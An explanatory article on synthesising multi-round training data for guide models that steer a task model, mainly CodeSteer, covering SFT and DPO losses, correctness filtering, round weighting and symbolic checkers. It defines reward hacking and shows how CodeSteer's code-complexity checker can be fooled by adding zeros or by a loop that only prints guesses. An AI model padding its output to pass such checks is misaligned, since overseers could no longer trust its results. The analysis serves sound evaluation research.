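# Synthesising training data for models that guide other models over several rounds

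## What is a guide model, and why must its training data be generated?

A guide model is a language model whose output is advice for another language model, the task model, which produces the answer. One message from the guide model is a piece of *guidance*. That message and the task model's reply make up a *round*, and the full record of one problem, from the question to the final answer, is a *trajectory*. Training usually changes only the guide model. The task model is often a commercial system that outsiders can use only through a paid interface, without access to its weights, and even when the weights are open, retraining a large model for one kind of work is expensive. A fixed prompt costs less, but *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (Koyluoglu, 2026) points out that such a prompt grows long and stays the same for every input, although different inputs need different advice.

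### The CodeSteer loop

In *CodeSteer*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, to guide OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. (In the abstract, the model is Llama-3-8B, the slightly older version.) It guides GPT-4o only on whether to reason in words or write a program and have a computer run it.

Choosing between code and written reasoning is hard because neither always works better. GPT-4o miscounted the r's in "strawberry" when it reasoned in words but got the count right in code. In BoxLift, a puzzle in which robots of different strengths lift boxes together, its program ran into an infinite loop, while its written reasoning was at least partly correct. Asking for code also doesn't ensure that the model uses it to solve the problem. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to combine 3, 5, 8 and 13 into 24, using two prompts that both called for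 code and differed only in wording. Under one, it wrote a program that tries every order of the numbers and every operator. Under the other, it first decided in words that (3 × 8) − (13 − 5) makes 24, when it makes 16, and then wrote a program to compute that one expression.

In the first round, the guide model receives only the question. It is instructed to choose code or text, give reasons and end with its guidance, without solving the problem. GPT-4o then returns a complete answer. From the second round on, the guide model also receives the whole exchange so far and reports from two automatic checkers. One checker has GPT-4o test its own answer with code, and the other rates the complexity of any program in the answer. The guide model can then sharpen its guidance, for instance by asking for a proper search in the game of 24. It can also switch method, for instance to text after several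 failed programs, or finalise, which means accepting the current answer and stopping. The system returns an answer after at most five rounds. This limit also keeps the exchange within the guide model's context window of about 8,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

GPT-4o gives a full answer in every round, whereas most multi-step agent tasks produce one only at the end, so a program can test the outcome wherever the guide model stops. This requires many questions with checkable answers, so Chen and colleagues built SymBench. They started from 45 tasks in two earlier collections whose makers had not released the full data or the programs that generate the questions. They kept 37 and rewrote the generators so that they could adjust the difficulty, for example by using larger numbers. The tasks include Sudoku, stacking blocks, editing strings by rule, working out dates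 and school mathematics. They randomly chose 28 tasks for training and held back the other nine, which include eight queens, long multiplication and the sliding game 2048. Each task has 100 test questions, and for the 28 training tasks these differ from the training questions.

Chen and colleagues chose benchmark tasks that remain hard for GPT-4o, but their difficulty varies widely. Without guidance, GPT-4o already solved 98% of the questions in Navigation, which asks whether a walker ends up back at the start, and none of the Sudokus. The held-out tasks also differ from the training tasks to varying degrees. Combinatorial Calculation, one of the nine held-out tasks, asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target from given integers in a fixed order, so it closely resembles the game of 24, one of the 28 training tasks.

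### Guidance as a decision process

CodeSteer's loop fits a description that Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Matryoshka*, had already worked out; the paper later appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Matryoshka Pilot* (2025). They treat multi-round guidance as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. The starting state is the question, $s_0 = x$. In round $t$ the guide model reads the state $s_{t-1}$ and writes guidance $a_t$, which is the action. An observation $o_t$ comes back, and both join the history:

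$$s_t = (s_{t-1}, a_t, o_t).$$

So the state is simply everything that has happened so far. An action is a whole message and not a single token. The task model is part of the environment, much as an opponent is in a board game: the guide model can act on it and see its response, but training cannot send a gradient (the signal that tells each weight how to change) through it. The reward comes from an outcome check on the final answer. For a single piece of guidance $g$ it is

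$$u(x, g) = \mathrm{eval}\big(x, M(x, g)\big),$$

where $M(x,g)$ is the task model's answer to question $x$ with guidance $g$, and $\mathrm{eval}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Where no reference answer exists, as in planning, $\mathrm{eval}$ records whether the plan succeeds when a program carries it out.

In CodeSteer, the observation is GPT-4o's answer plus the checkers' reports, and finalising is one more action. The guide model has no answer key when in use, so it has to learn when to stop. When Li and colleagues collect data, by contrast, the observation includes the verdict of the outcome check, and the rounds continue until the verdict is positive or the limit $T$ is reached. *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adapts the set-up to agents that use tools and lets the guide model either advise or abstain before each response of the task model. The guide model's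 input includes its own earlier advice, but the task model gets each piece of advice in a temporary request that is not kept in its permanent record.

### Why nobody has the data

Mathematics problems come with answers and programming exercises come with tests, but neither includes the message that would have led GPT-4o from a wrong answer in round two to a right one in round three. Li and colleagues call this the lack of ground-truth guidance. Experts could write such messages, but they would have to know how the particular task model tends to respond, and they would have to start again for the next model.

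This dependence on the task model is the deeper difficulty. A reader can't grade guidance from the text alone, because its value depends on what another model does with it. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a travel agent model that searches for flights reliably but sometimes guesses the passenger's identifier when it books. Advice to look up the identifier fixes the error. More detailed advice on searching for flights is equally sound but changes nothing, since the model already searches well. With a different task model, the search advice might help and the identifier advice might change nothing.

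Sensible-looking advice can also do harm. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, had an untrained guide model comment on the first attempts of GPT-4.1 mini at tax calculations, and accuracy fell from 64.8% to 52.0%. Their test set had only 25 cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it is a warning against taking plausible text for training data. Lingam, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *ExecTune*, put a related point into a formula. They write $q(s,z)$ for the probability that the task model successfully carries out strategy $z$ in state $s$, and call its average over the strategies a guide model produces

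$$\alpha(s) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_g(\cdot \mid s)}\,[\,q(s,z)\,]$$

the guide's *executability*, with $\pi_g$ standing for the guide model. Under their assumptions, the shortfall of the guided system against a strong reference model is at most a constant times the average of $1 - \alpha(s)$. A brilliant plan that the task model cannot follow counts for nothing.

Researchers can avoid both obstacles by generating guidance, passing it to the task model and grading the model's answer with an outcome check. They need a way to recognise a good answer, but they don't need to know in advance what good guidance looks like. Chen and colleagues collected 12,043 successful trajectories for supervised fine-tuning and 5,480 preference pairs this way. However, the grade is a noisy measure of the guidance. If GPT-4o solves 98% of the Navigation questions alone, a correct answer there is little evidence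 that the guidance helped. A task model can also receive good guidance and still answer wrongly because of an arithmetic mistake.

### The two training losses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the guide model to reproduce example guidance. With $s$ for the history before the round, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,g)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta\big(g_l \mid g_{<l},\, s\big)\right].$$

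$\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $g$ is a piece of guidance of $L$ tokens, $g_l$ is its $l$-th token, and $g_{<l}$ are the tokens before $g_l$. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the guide model with weights $\theta$ assigns to a token. The loss falls as the example's tokens become more probable. It doesn't account for one example being better than another, so training on a trajectory that reached the right answer after four detours also trains the model to reproduce the detours.

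Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced for human preferences, addresses this with pairs. Each pair has the same history $s$, a better piece of guidance $g^+$ and a worse one $g^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,g^+,g^-)\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(g^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g^+\mid s)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(g^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g^-\mid s)}\right)\right].$$

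$\mathcal{P}$ is the set of pairs. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the guide model after SFT. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model near the reference; CodeSteer uses $\beta = 0.1$. At the start of training, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so both logarithms are zero and the loss for a pair is $-\log 0.5 \approx 0.693$. With this $\beta$, if training doubles the probability of $g^+$ and halves that of $g^-$, the loss drops to about 0.626.

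The formula comes from a reward that never appears in it. Rafailov and colleagues start from the aim of maximising a reward $r$ while paying a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The best possible model $\pi^*$ for that aim satisfies

$$r(s,g) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(g\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s),$$

where $Z(s)$ is a normalising term that is very costly to compute. They then assume that $g^+$ beats $g^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(s,g^+) - r(s,g^-))$, the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. In the difference $Z(s)$ cancels, and the loss above remains. The cancellation works only if both pieces of guidance answer the same history, a condition that constrains how anyone can build pairs from later rounds.

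Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no stored pairs because the guide model writes new guidance during training. The task model responds to that guidance, and the reward for its response is used to update the guide model. This requires repeated calls to the task model throughout training. Asawa and colleagues put the total at 32,000 calls for a run with 200 questions, 20 passes and eight attempts per question.

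All of these methods can lead to *reward hacking*, in which the guide model raises its training score without doing what the designers wanted the score to measure. Stored data is especially prone to *distribution drift*, in which the situations in the training data increasingly differ from those that arise in use.

### From single hints to several rounds

*Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) trained small T5 models, with 220 or 750 million parameters, to write one hint per input for larger models such as ChatGPT. For news summaries the hint was a list of keywords, which could still be built from existing articles and reference summaries. A standard extraction algorithm proposed keywords, and the researchers kept those that occurred in the reference summary. SFT taught the small model to predict the list from the article alone.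 RL then rewarded it more when ChatGPT's summary overlapped more with the reference, adding one point for each keyword that appeared in the reference and deducting 0.2 for each that did not. With 4,000 training articles, ChatGPT's scores on two measures of word overlap rose by 4–13%.

This worked because a good summary already contains the words needed for a good keyword list, but a solved Sudoku doesn't contain the advice that would have turned a failing program into one that searches for the solution. The hint also came before the answer and depended only on the input, so the small model never had to respond to a mistake.

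In 2024, *Matryoshka* introduced a guide model that revises its guidance after a failure. That guidance can be a breakdown of the problem, a draft plan or a summary of the user's history. CodeSteer followed in 2025. Later that year, Asawa and colleagues trained a guide model without example guidance, using RL on the final outcome. In their software-engineering experiment, the guide model wrote new advice after every five steps the task model took. In 2026, Koyluoglu had a teacher model read the task model's graded attempts and write the advice that would have helped. The guide model then learned to write that advice from the question alone.

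Papers name the guide model after its job, and the names overlap. A *controller* directs how the task model approaches a problem, as in *Matryoshka* and CodeSteer. A *critic* comments on a finished draft so that the task model can revise it; *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) scores each critique by the revisions it leads to. A *tutor* writes for a learner and aims to improve what the learner can do afterwards, which giving away the answer would not achieve.

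An *advisor* makes suggestions to the task model, which does the work and can ignore them. The advisor need not be the smaller model. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial tool in which the stronger model, Opus, advises the cheaper Sonnet or Haiku when they reach a decision they cannot reasonably make. Opus returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop.

An *orchestrator* divides a problem among several task models. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (Nielsen, Cetin et al., 2025) uses RL to train a seven-billion-parameter orchestrator that writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step specifies a subtask, the model that should do it and the earlier results that this model may see. In its basic form, the orchestrator fixes the whole plan before any task model starts, so it cannot react to a bad intermediate result. A further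 round of training lets it read the outcome and plan again. *E$^3$-Orch* (2026) trains an orchestrator to adapt as the state of the task changes, so it is closer to CodeSteer's loop.

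## How are multi-round demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning produced?

To fine-tune a guide model, researchers need complete examples of guidance over several rounds. For CodeSteer, Chen and colleagues produced these by having GPT-4o play both the guide model and the task model. As the guide, GPT-4o got a longer prompt than the trained guide model gets in use, and this prompt included background knowledge and hints. These raised the share of problems that the pair solved, and the two automatic checkers raised it further. Chen and colleagues added the whole trajectory to the training set if its final answer passed the outcome check and discarded it otherwise.

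Some versions of the hinted prompt left every choice to GPT-4o, while others forced it to switch from code to text or from text to code. The forced switches made the data more varied and added examples of a guide changing method partway through. GPT-4o would probably have produced fewer of these examples if it had chosen freely, because it could have stopped as soon as its first method worked.

The 12,043 trajectories cover 28 tasks, about 430 per task. The counts range from 330 for BoxNet, in which robot arms pass coloured boxes to matching targets, to 792 for the game of 24. They hardly reflect how hard the tasks are. The training set has 400 successes for Sudoku and 397 for String Synthesis, which asks what remains after blocks combine according to a list of rules. But on the test set, the hinted pair solved 98% of the Sudokus and only 20% of the String Synthesis questions. If the training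 questions were as hard as the test questions, the 397 String Synthesis successes took about 2,000 attempts. Those successes probably over-represent easy questions, which pass the filter more often.

### What the correctness filter lets through

A short calculation shows how much poor guidance gets past this filter. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the demonstrator's guidance is good, and the task model succeeds with probability $p_1$ after good guidance and $p_0$ after poor guidance. Among the trajectories that pass the filter, the share with good guidance is

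$$\lambda' = \frac{\lambda\, p_1}{\lambda\, p_1 + (1-\lambda)\, p_0}.$$

This example assumes that half the guidance is good before filtering. It uses GPT-4o's success rate on the question alone as a rough stand-in for $p_0$, and its rate with the finished CodeSteer for $p_1$. For Sudoku, the rates are 0% and 100%, so all the guidance that passes the filter is good. For the game of 24, they are 17% and 93%, so the filter raises the good share from 50% to about 85%. For Navigation, they are 98% and 99%, so the filter barely changes the good share. Navigation still contributes 503 trajectories, more than Sudoku.

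The filter also keeps trajectories with detours, such as starting with text, failing and only then switching to code. The forced switches are designed to create these detours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that many of their correct trajectories are still suboptimal and say this is why they added DPO.

The same problem arises in training agents. *GeoDisaster* (2026), which trains a group of cooperating agents to analyse disasters, describes runs in which one agent breaks the rules for its step but the group still completes the task because later actions make up for the error. The paper argues that a model trained on such runs learns to tolerate violations and does worse when conditions change.

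One response is to check more than the answer. *OffSeeker* (2026), which trains models to research questions on the web, also rejects trajectories with tool errors or a broken format, and then has a language model rate the overall quality. This filter left 33,000 trajectories. The last check depends on a language model's rating, though, and guidance is hard to grade by reading it. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) weights its training examples by the quality of the outcome, the exploration and the number of steps, instead of simply accepting or rejecting them. The factor for length falls from 1.5 for the shortest trajectories to 1.0 at 120 steps, and stays at 1.0 for longer ones.

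A strict filter can also discard good work. In *Terminal-World* (2026), which trains agents to use a computer's command line, four language models judged 300 trajectories that had failed the automatic check. By majority vote, they judged that about 68% had completed the task. The judges may all be too lenient, so the true figure could be lower. But the paper also found that training the model to avoid failed trajectories worked worse than leaving them out, which fits its explanation that most of their steps were sound. In CodeSteer, GPT-4o tidies the format of answers where necessary before fixed rules grade them, which should prevent some false failures.

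### Gradient cancellation and round weights

Detours do particular damage in the first round. Chen and colleagues give an example in which two trajectories both reach the correct answer: code → return, and text → code → return. "Return" here means finalising the answer. Both start from the same question, so they give the guide model conflicting targets for its first message. If $p$ is the probability that it starts with code, the part of the SFT loss that depends on this choice is

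$$\mathcal{L}(p) = -\,w_{\text{code}} \log p \;-\; w_{\text{text}} \log (1-p),$$

where $w_{\text{code}}$ and $w_{\text{text}}$ are the total weights of the examples that start each way. The loss is lowest at

$$p^* = \frac{w_{\text{code}}}{w_{\text{code}} + w_{\text{text}}}.$$

With one trajectory of each kind and equal weights, $p^*$ is one half. At that point the gradients from the two examples are equal and opposite, which Chen and colleagues call gradient cancellation. The guide model can't learn from this pair that code is the better start, even though text failed and code worked in the second trajectory.

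To remedy this, they double the weight of the last two rounds of every trajectory. They reason that these rounds matter most, since the task model writes a new answer each time and earlier rounds mainly provide background. In code → return, both rounds are among the last two, so the choice to open with code gets weight 2. In text → code → return, the choice to open with text comes before the last two rounds and keeps weight 1. With these weights, the best $p$ becomes two thirds.

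The remedy stops working if text sometimes succeeds on the first try, because text → return then also passes the filter and its opening gets a weight of 2. Text openings then have a total weight of 3 and code openings have 2, so the guide model learns to prefer text.

| Trajectories in the training set | Share for code, equal weights | Share for code, last two rounds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| code → return; text → code → return | 1/2 | 2/3 |
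| the same two, plus text → return | 1/3 | 2/5 |
| one code → return; three text → code → return | 1/4 | 2/5 |

In the last row, text comes out ahead only because the demonstrator took the detour more often, which could happen if many prompts forced a switch from text to code. The weights depend on how far a round is from the end, not on how often an opening succeeds. Discarding the failed attempts removed that information. If text → return is right once in ten attempts and code → return nine times in ten, a single success of each looks the same in the training set.

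Giving early rounds no weight would be a stronger version of the remedy. The guide model would still read the failed attempt with text in the history, but it would learn only the switch to code and the decision to stop. Code's share would then be 100% in the first and third rows and 50% in the second. Chen and colleagues report results only for doubling.

Guide models trained with SFT alone, before any DPO, scored 79.1 across all 37 tasks with the weighting and 77.6 without it. The score divides the success rate on each task by the best rate among the compared methods, then averages the results. With the weighting, the score on the 28 training tasks barely changed, from 79.7 to 80.0, while the score on the nine held-out tasks rose from 70.9 to 76.2.

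The gains vary more across tasks than these averages suggest. Success in the game of 24 rose from 46% to 93%, and without that task the average for the training tasks would have fallen. Among the held-out tasks, five improved and four got worse. String Splitting, a puzzle about taking machines apart and recombining the parts, rose from 31% to 56% and accounts for about half the gain. Combinatorial Calculation fell from 88% to 76%, although it resembles the game of 24. The weighting probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain because each task has only 100 questions and each version has one result.

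### Learning without the demonstrator's hints

The trained guide model has to manage without the hints that GPT-4o had. If $q(g \mid s, h)$ is the probability that the demonstrator writes guidance $g$ after history $s$ with hint $h$, then a model that sees only $s$ can at best learn the average

$$\pi_\theta(g \mid s) = \sum_h P(h \mid s)\, q(g \mid s, h),$$

where $P(h \mid s)$ is how often hint $h$ accompanied history $s$ in the training set. This costs nothing if the history already determines the hint. A rule such as "use a search program for this kind of puzzle" is of that sort, since the guide model can recognise the puzzle from the question. But if the hint contains a fact that the history doesn't reveal, the guide model can only guess, and it has learned to write as if it knew.

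After SFT, CodeSteer's guide model scored 79.1 without hints, while GPT-4o in the guide role scored 74.8 with them. Both had the checkers. The filter probably explains part of this lead, because the small model imitated only GPT-4o's successes. The lead was larger on the held-out tasks (76.2 against 67.9) than on the training tasks (80.0 against 77.0), so the small model had learned more than which method suits each training task. On Blocksworld, however, where a robot stacks blocks in a given order, it solved 50% of the questions and the hinted GPT-4o solved 60%.

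In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave their demonstrator the more troublesome kind of hint. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open programming model, as both task model and critic. The task model wrote a program for each of 18,820 programming problems. They tested each program in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) and based the hint on the result. If every test passed, they told the demonstrator that the program was correct and recommended brief praise. If every test failed, they recommended a fresh start. For partial successes they provided a test input with the expected and actual outputs, and for crashes they provided the error message.

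Xie and colleagues gave the critic this hint when it wrote its critique, told it not to mention the hint, and dropped critiques that did. They then removed the hints and fine-tuned the critic to write the same critiques from the problem and the program alone. They don't describe also filtering critiques by whether they led to a correct revision.

On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the task model solved 7.88% at its first attempt. One critique from the hinted critic raised this to 11.76%, while one from the fine-tuned critic, which had no hints, raised it only to 8.36%. That was the same result as when the untrained model criticised its own work.

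| Critic | Solved after one revision | Wrong programs made right | Right programs made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with hints | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Untrained, without hints | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| After SFT, without hints | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |

The fine-tuned critic repaired nearly as many wrong programs as the hinted one. But it also caused right programs to become wrong on 3.03% of all problems, more than a third of the 7.88% that had been right. It did get better at telling right programs from wrong ones, and its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, rose from 61.19 to 68.55. One likely reason for the damage is that the demonstrations for failed programs were written with certain knowledge that the programs had failed. When the trained critic mistakes a right program for a wrong one, it advises changing it just as firmly. CodeSteer's guide model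 runs less risk of this because, when in use, it still gets a report on whether the current answer is correct, though the report can be wrong.

Li and colleagues used demonstrations in *Matryoshka* only as a warm-up for preference training. They had a GPT model plan and carry out 400 tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. It succeeded in 277, and they kept only the plans as targets for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They took the planning parts of 216 programs by GPT-3.5 for school mathematics. Both sets are much smaller than CodeSteer's total of 12,043 trajectories, but CodeSteer has only about 430 per task.

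The warm-up on demonstrations raised success on 134 ALFWorld test tasks from 81.34% to 88.06%, a gain of nine tasks. Eight of the nine came from one category, examining an object under a desk lamp, where successes rose from two to ten out of 18. Two rounds of DPO then raised overall success to 95.52%, which was more than half of the total improvement. In tutoring, researchers can also fine-tune on guidance that human tutors have already written for learners.

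### Repairing failed trajectories

Discarding failed trajectories wastes the calls that produced them. It also removes many of the histories in which something has gone wrong, and a guide model that hasn't been trained on such histories can compound the errors in them. Several projects in 2026 therefore tried to repair failed trajectories instead. These projects train models that use tools or act as agents, so their results apply to guide models only by analogy.

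Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, trained a model that can run code and search for information. They generated two trajectories for each of 10,000 questions. Of these 20,000 trajectories, 8,413 ended in a correct answer, but a scoring formula put 2,475 of those in the low-quality group for hedging words such as "maybe", excess length or repetition. The formula compared length with that of the shortest correct trajectory for the same question. Such a score would rate text → code → return lower when code → return was available, and the training data would lose an example of recovery.

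A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, then rewrote each low-quality or wrong trajectory, given its question. Gong and colleagues kept the new version if it scored high enough, which was the case for 1,491 of the 2,475 correct but low-quality trajectories and 5,687 of the 11,587 wrong ones. Adding these to the 5,938 trajectories that were already good brought the training set to 13,116. The share of questions longer than 60 tokens rose by 3.2%, which suggests that repair brings back some of the harder questions that a filter removes.

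Adding the repaired trajectories more than doubled the data but made little difference to the average result. After SFT alone, the model averaged 28.84 on four benchmarks with them and 28.77 without them. Gong and colleagues call the drop without repair significant, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. However, scores were slightly higher with repair on three of the four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for example, accuracy was 77.63% with repair and 75.82% without. On the fourth, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, the model solved one fewer problem with repair.

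Other projects correct single decisions and leave the rest of the trajectory unchanged. For *Motif 3* (2026), a general-purpose language model, the developers used a preliminary model to find where unsuccessful trajectories tended to go wrong. They then generated similar situations and collected corrected actions for them, given the preceding history. *GeoDisaster* replaces each faulty action with one that passes automatic checks, and computes the loss on that action alone. Training a guide model this way would teach it to recover from an earlier mistake without also teaching it to make that mistake, so it would avoid the conflict that round weighting only reduces.

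The model being trained can also produce the repairs. *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (2026) collects the current model's failures, such as following a malicious instruction hidden in its input, and prompts the same model to propose repairs. These failures match the mistakes the model makes at that stage of training, whereas CodeSteer's demonstrations contain only GPT-4o's mistakes.

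A cheaper method is to relabel failed trajectories. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) turns a run that missed its goal into a correct demonstration of a goal that it did reach. On web navigation and tool use, this beat SFT on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 points, and relabelling 3,000 trajectories cost $2.98. The method is less suited to guidance. GPT-4o's failed attempt at 24, (3 × 8) − (13 − 5), is a correct way to make 16 from the same numbers. But the guidance behind it led GPT-4o to guess instead of search, and it would still be bad advice if the target were 16.

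Repairing a guide's trajectory also takes more work than rewriting text. Changing the guidance in round two invalidates the task model's old reply and everything after it. The researcher has to rerun the task model from that round on and repeat the outcome check, and the new trajectory may fail too.

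## What can symbolic verifiers check, and what do they miss?

Besides the outcome check, CodeSteer uses two automatic checkers whose results go to the guide model. The *self-answer checker* runs GPT-4o's test of its own answer, and the *symbolic checker* scores only the form of GPT-4o's program. A pass means something different for each of the three checks, although they all run code and so look equally objective.

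An answer that passes the outcome check obeys the task's rules on that one question. It may still be a lucky guess, in which case it is weak evidence that the guidance was good. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers used in RL, points out that designers have to decide whether accepting such an answer counts as an error. If they want the reward to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached by flawed steps is a false positive.

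The self-answer checker tests an answer with a program that GPT-4o writes. GPT-4o receives the question and the answer and has to write code that tests every constraint and returns either "Correct" or the reason the answer fails. The guide model can use that reason in its next message. For a Sudoku, the program is easy to write because it only has to look for repeated digits and compare the grid with the digits in the question. The Reversi task, which asks for the final board after a series of moves, is harder to check because the program has to replay every move. If GPT-4o misread a rule when it answered, it may misread the rule again when it writes the test and accept a wrong answer.

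A program that does well with the symbolic checker contains features such as loops and arithmetic. These features suggest that the program computes something rather than just printing a guess, but they are not evidence that the answer is right.

### Why generated tasks come with exact checks

A program that writes questions starts with each question as data and then turns it into text. For a Reversi question, it picks a board and a list of moves and describes them in sentences. It can then apply the moves to the board and store the result as the answer key. Chen and colleagues published their scripts along with the test questions, so anyone can generate more.

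Many puzzles have several right answers, so comparing a response with one stored answer can reject correct ones. With the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4, both 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 and (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 make 24. A rule-based checker accepts both because it evaluates the expression and confirms that each number occurs exactly once. Optimisation is harder to check. In BoxLift, the robots should lift all the boxes in as few steps as possible, and a program can confirm that a plan is valid without confirming that no shorter plan exists.

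Word problems can be checked exactly in a similar way. Researchers write a problem in formal notation, alter it, and have a solver compute the new answer. A language model then translates the altered problem back into prose. The solver guarantees that the answer is correct for the formal problem, but it doesn't check whether the prose describes the same problem.

A language model has a small part in CodeSteer's outcome check too, because GPT-4o tidies answers into a form that the exact rules can process. Chen and colleagues also stop any program after 30 seconds and either count the attempt as a failure or pass the error on to the next round. A correct search that needs a minute is therefore treated the same as one that never ends.

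### How the symbolic checker scores a program

The symbolic checker is a short Python script. It first parses GPT-4o's program into a syntax tree, a data structure in which every loop, import and calculation is a separate node. If the program isn't valid Python, the script returns an error message and a score of 0. Otherwise it visits every node and applies three tests:

- A `for` or `while` loop marks the program as searching.
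- An import of `itertools`, Python's library for permutations and combinations, also marks it as searching.
- A calculation with two operands, such as `a * c`, marks it as numerical and adds 0.25 to the score.

The script then searches the program's plain text for `eval(` and `exec(`, which run a string as code, and for signs that the program inserts values into strings. If it finds any of these, it marks the program as symbolic. The guide model receives a summary of the marks and the total score. If the score is below 2.0, CodeSteer adds a warning that the program may not be complex enough. The paper's abridged listing gives a weight only for arithmetic, but that is enough to show how the checker can go wrong.

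The checker is meant to distinguish programs that search for an answer from programs that only compute a guess. GPT-4o wrote one of each for the game of 24, and the one that didn't search only computed (3 × 8) − (13 − 5), which is wrong.

| Feature | Program with the guessed expression | Program that searches |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | none | three, one inside another |
| `itertools` | not imported | imported, but the test misses it |
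| Arithmetic | three operations, 0.75 points | one operation, 0.25 points |
| String evaluation | none | `eval` and formatted strings |

The guess gets only the numerical mark and 0.75 points, so the guide model receives the warning and has a reason to ask for a proper search. The search program gets the marks for searching and symbolic work, but its arithmetic scores lower than the guess's because it builds its expressions as strings, and the tree doesn't show calculations inside a string. Only the subtraction that compares each result with 24 counts. The program avoids the warning only if its loops and string evaluation add the other 1.75 points.

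The checker misses the import because the printed code looks for "itertools" in the name of the first thing imported, which is "permutations" in GPT-4o's line `from itertools import permutations, product`. The test would have worked for `import itertools`. Here the loops set the same mark anyway, so the mistake affects only the explanation and any points for the import.

### False alarms and misses

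Short programs cause false alarms. `print("strawberry".count("r"))` gives the right answer but scores 0, because it contains no loop, import or arithmetic and doesn't evaluate a string. Even a full search can look trivial. A single Python expression can solve the eight queens puzzle by going through all 40,320 ways to place one queen in each row and column. The checker ignores the loop inside that expression because Python stores it as a different kind of node from an ordinary loop. If the program imports `permutations` by name, it gets 0.5 points for one addition and one subtraction, and the summary doesn't mention a search.

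A false alarm wastes a round and can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, because GPT-4o writes a completely new answer when the guide model's feedback prompts it to write a more elaborate program.

The checker also misses programs that only look elaborate. Adding zero five times would raise the guessed expression's score from 0.75 to 2.0 and remove the warning. A loop counts as a search even if it does nothing useful. *Code-as-Symbolic-Planner* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025), which describes a related system for planning robot actions, happens to include such a program. Asked to rearrange nine blocks, GPT-4o guessed six moves, typed them into a list and used a loop to print them. CodeSteer's checker would label that loop "systematic search", but the plan fails at the fourth move, which takes block H from under block D.

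Even so, the guide's next message in that example was to use a real search algorithm. GPT-4o wrote a depth-first search, which follows one line of moves as far as it goes before trying another, but it timed out. After more guidance, GPT-4o switched to A*, which tries the most promising moves first, and the guide accepted the answer. A guide that reads the program can disregard a misleading summary, and Chen and colleagues intend the score to inform the decision without determining it.

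Researchers can measure how often a checker of this kind errs. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) uses nine syntax-tree checkers to find specific faults in generated programs, such as storing amounts of money as inexact decimals. Before the experiment, the checkers had to flag eleven programs with known faults and pass eleven clean ones. Development revealed two defects in the checkers, and the tests for these were kept permanently in the test set. A similar set for CodeSteer would include the one-line search and the loop that prints guesses. Chen and colleagues instead judged their checkers by how success rates changed without them.

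### What the checkers add

With GPT-4o as the guide, the average normalised score was 74.8 with both checkers, 69.5 without the symbolic checker and 67.0 without the self-answer checker. The trained system's score fell from 86.4 to 77.3 without the symbolic checker and to 75.0 without the self-answer checker. Removing either checker lowered its score more than removing DPO, which lowered it to 79.1.

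Chen and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the guide model for these comparisons. If they used the same weights, the model was missing a report it had received throughout training, and some of its larger drops come from the unfamiliar input. The prompted GPT-4o had not been trained to expect the reports, so its drops of 5.3 and 7.8 points are probably the better measure of how much the reports help a guide.

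Removing either checker also hurt the trained system more on the nine held-out tasks than on the training tasks. Its held-out score fell from 81.3 to 68.6 without the symbolic checker and to 64.2 without the self-answer checker, while its training-task score fell from 88.1 to 80.1 and 78.5. On familiar tasks the guide model can partly rely on what it learned about each puzzle, so it depends less on the reports.

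If the self-answer checker works because some answers are easier to test than to find, it should help most with planning puzzles such as eight queens and less with tasks such as Reversi, where GPT-4o has to carry out given instructions. Chen and colleagues sort their tasks into planning, execution and reasoning, and averaging their results within each group gives a rough test. The figures are percentage-point changes in the plain success rate.

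| Change | 15 planning tasks | 15 execution tasks | 7 reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted guide, no symbolic checker | −3.9 | −3.7 | −3.0 |
| Prompted guide, no self-answer checker | −9.5 | −3.4 | −3.6 |
| Trained guide, no symbolic checker | −11.4 | −4.9 | −5.1 |
| Trained guide, no self-answer checker | −14.3 | −5.7 | −7.6 |

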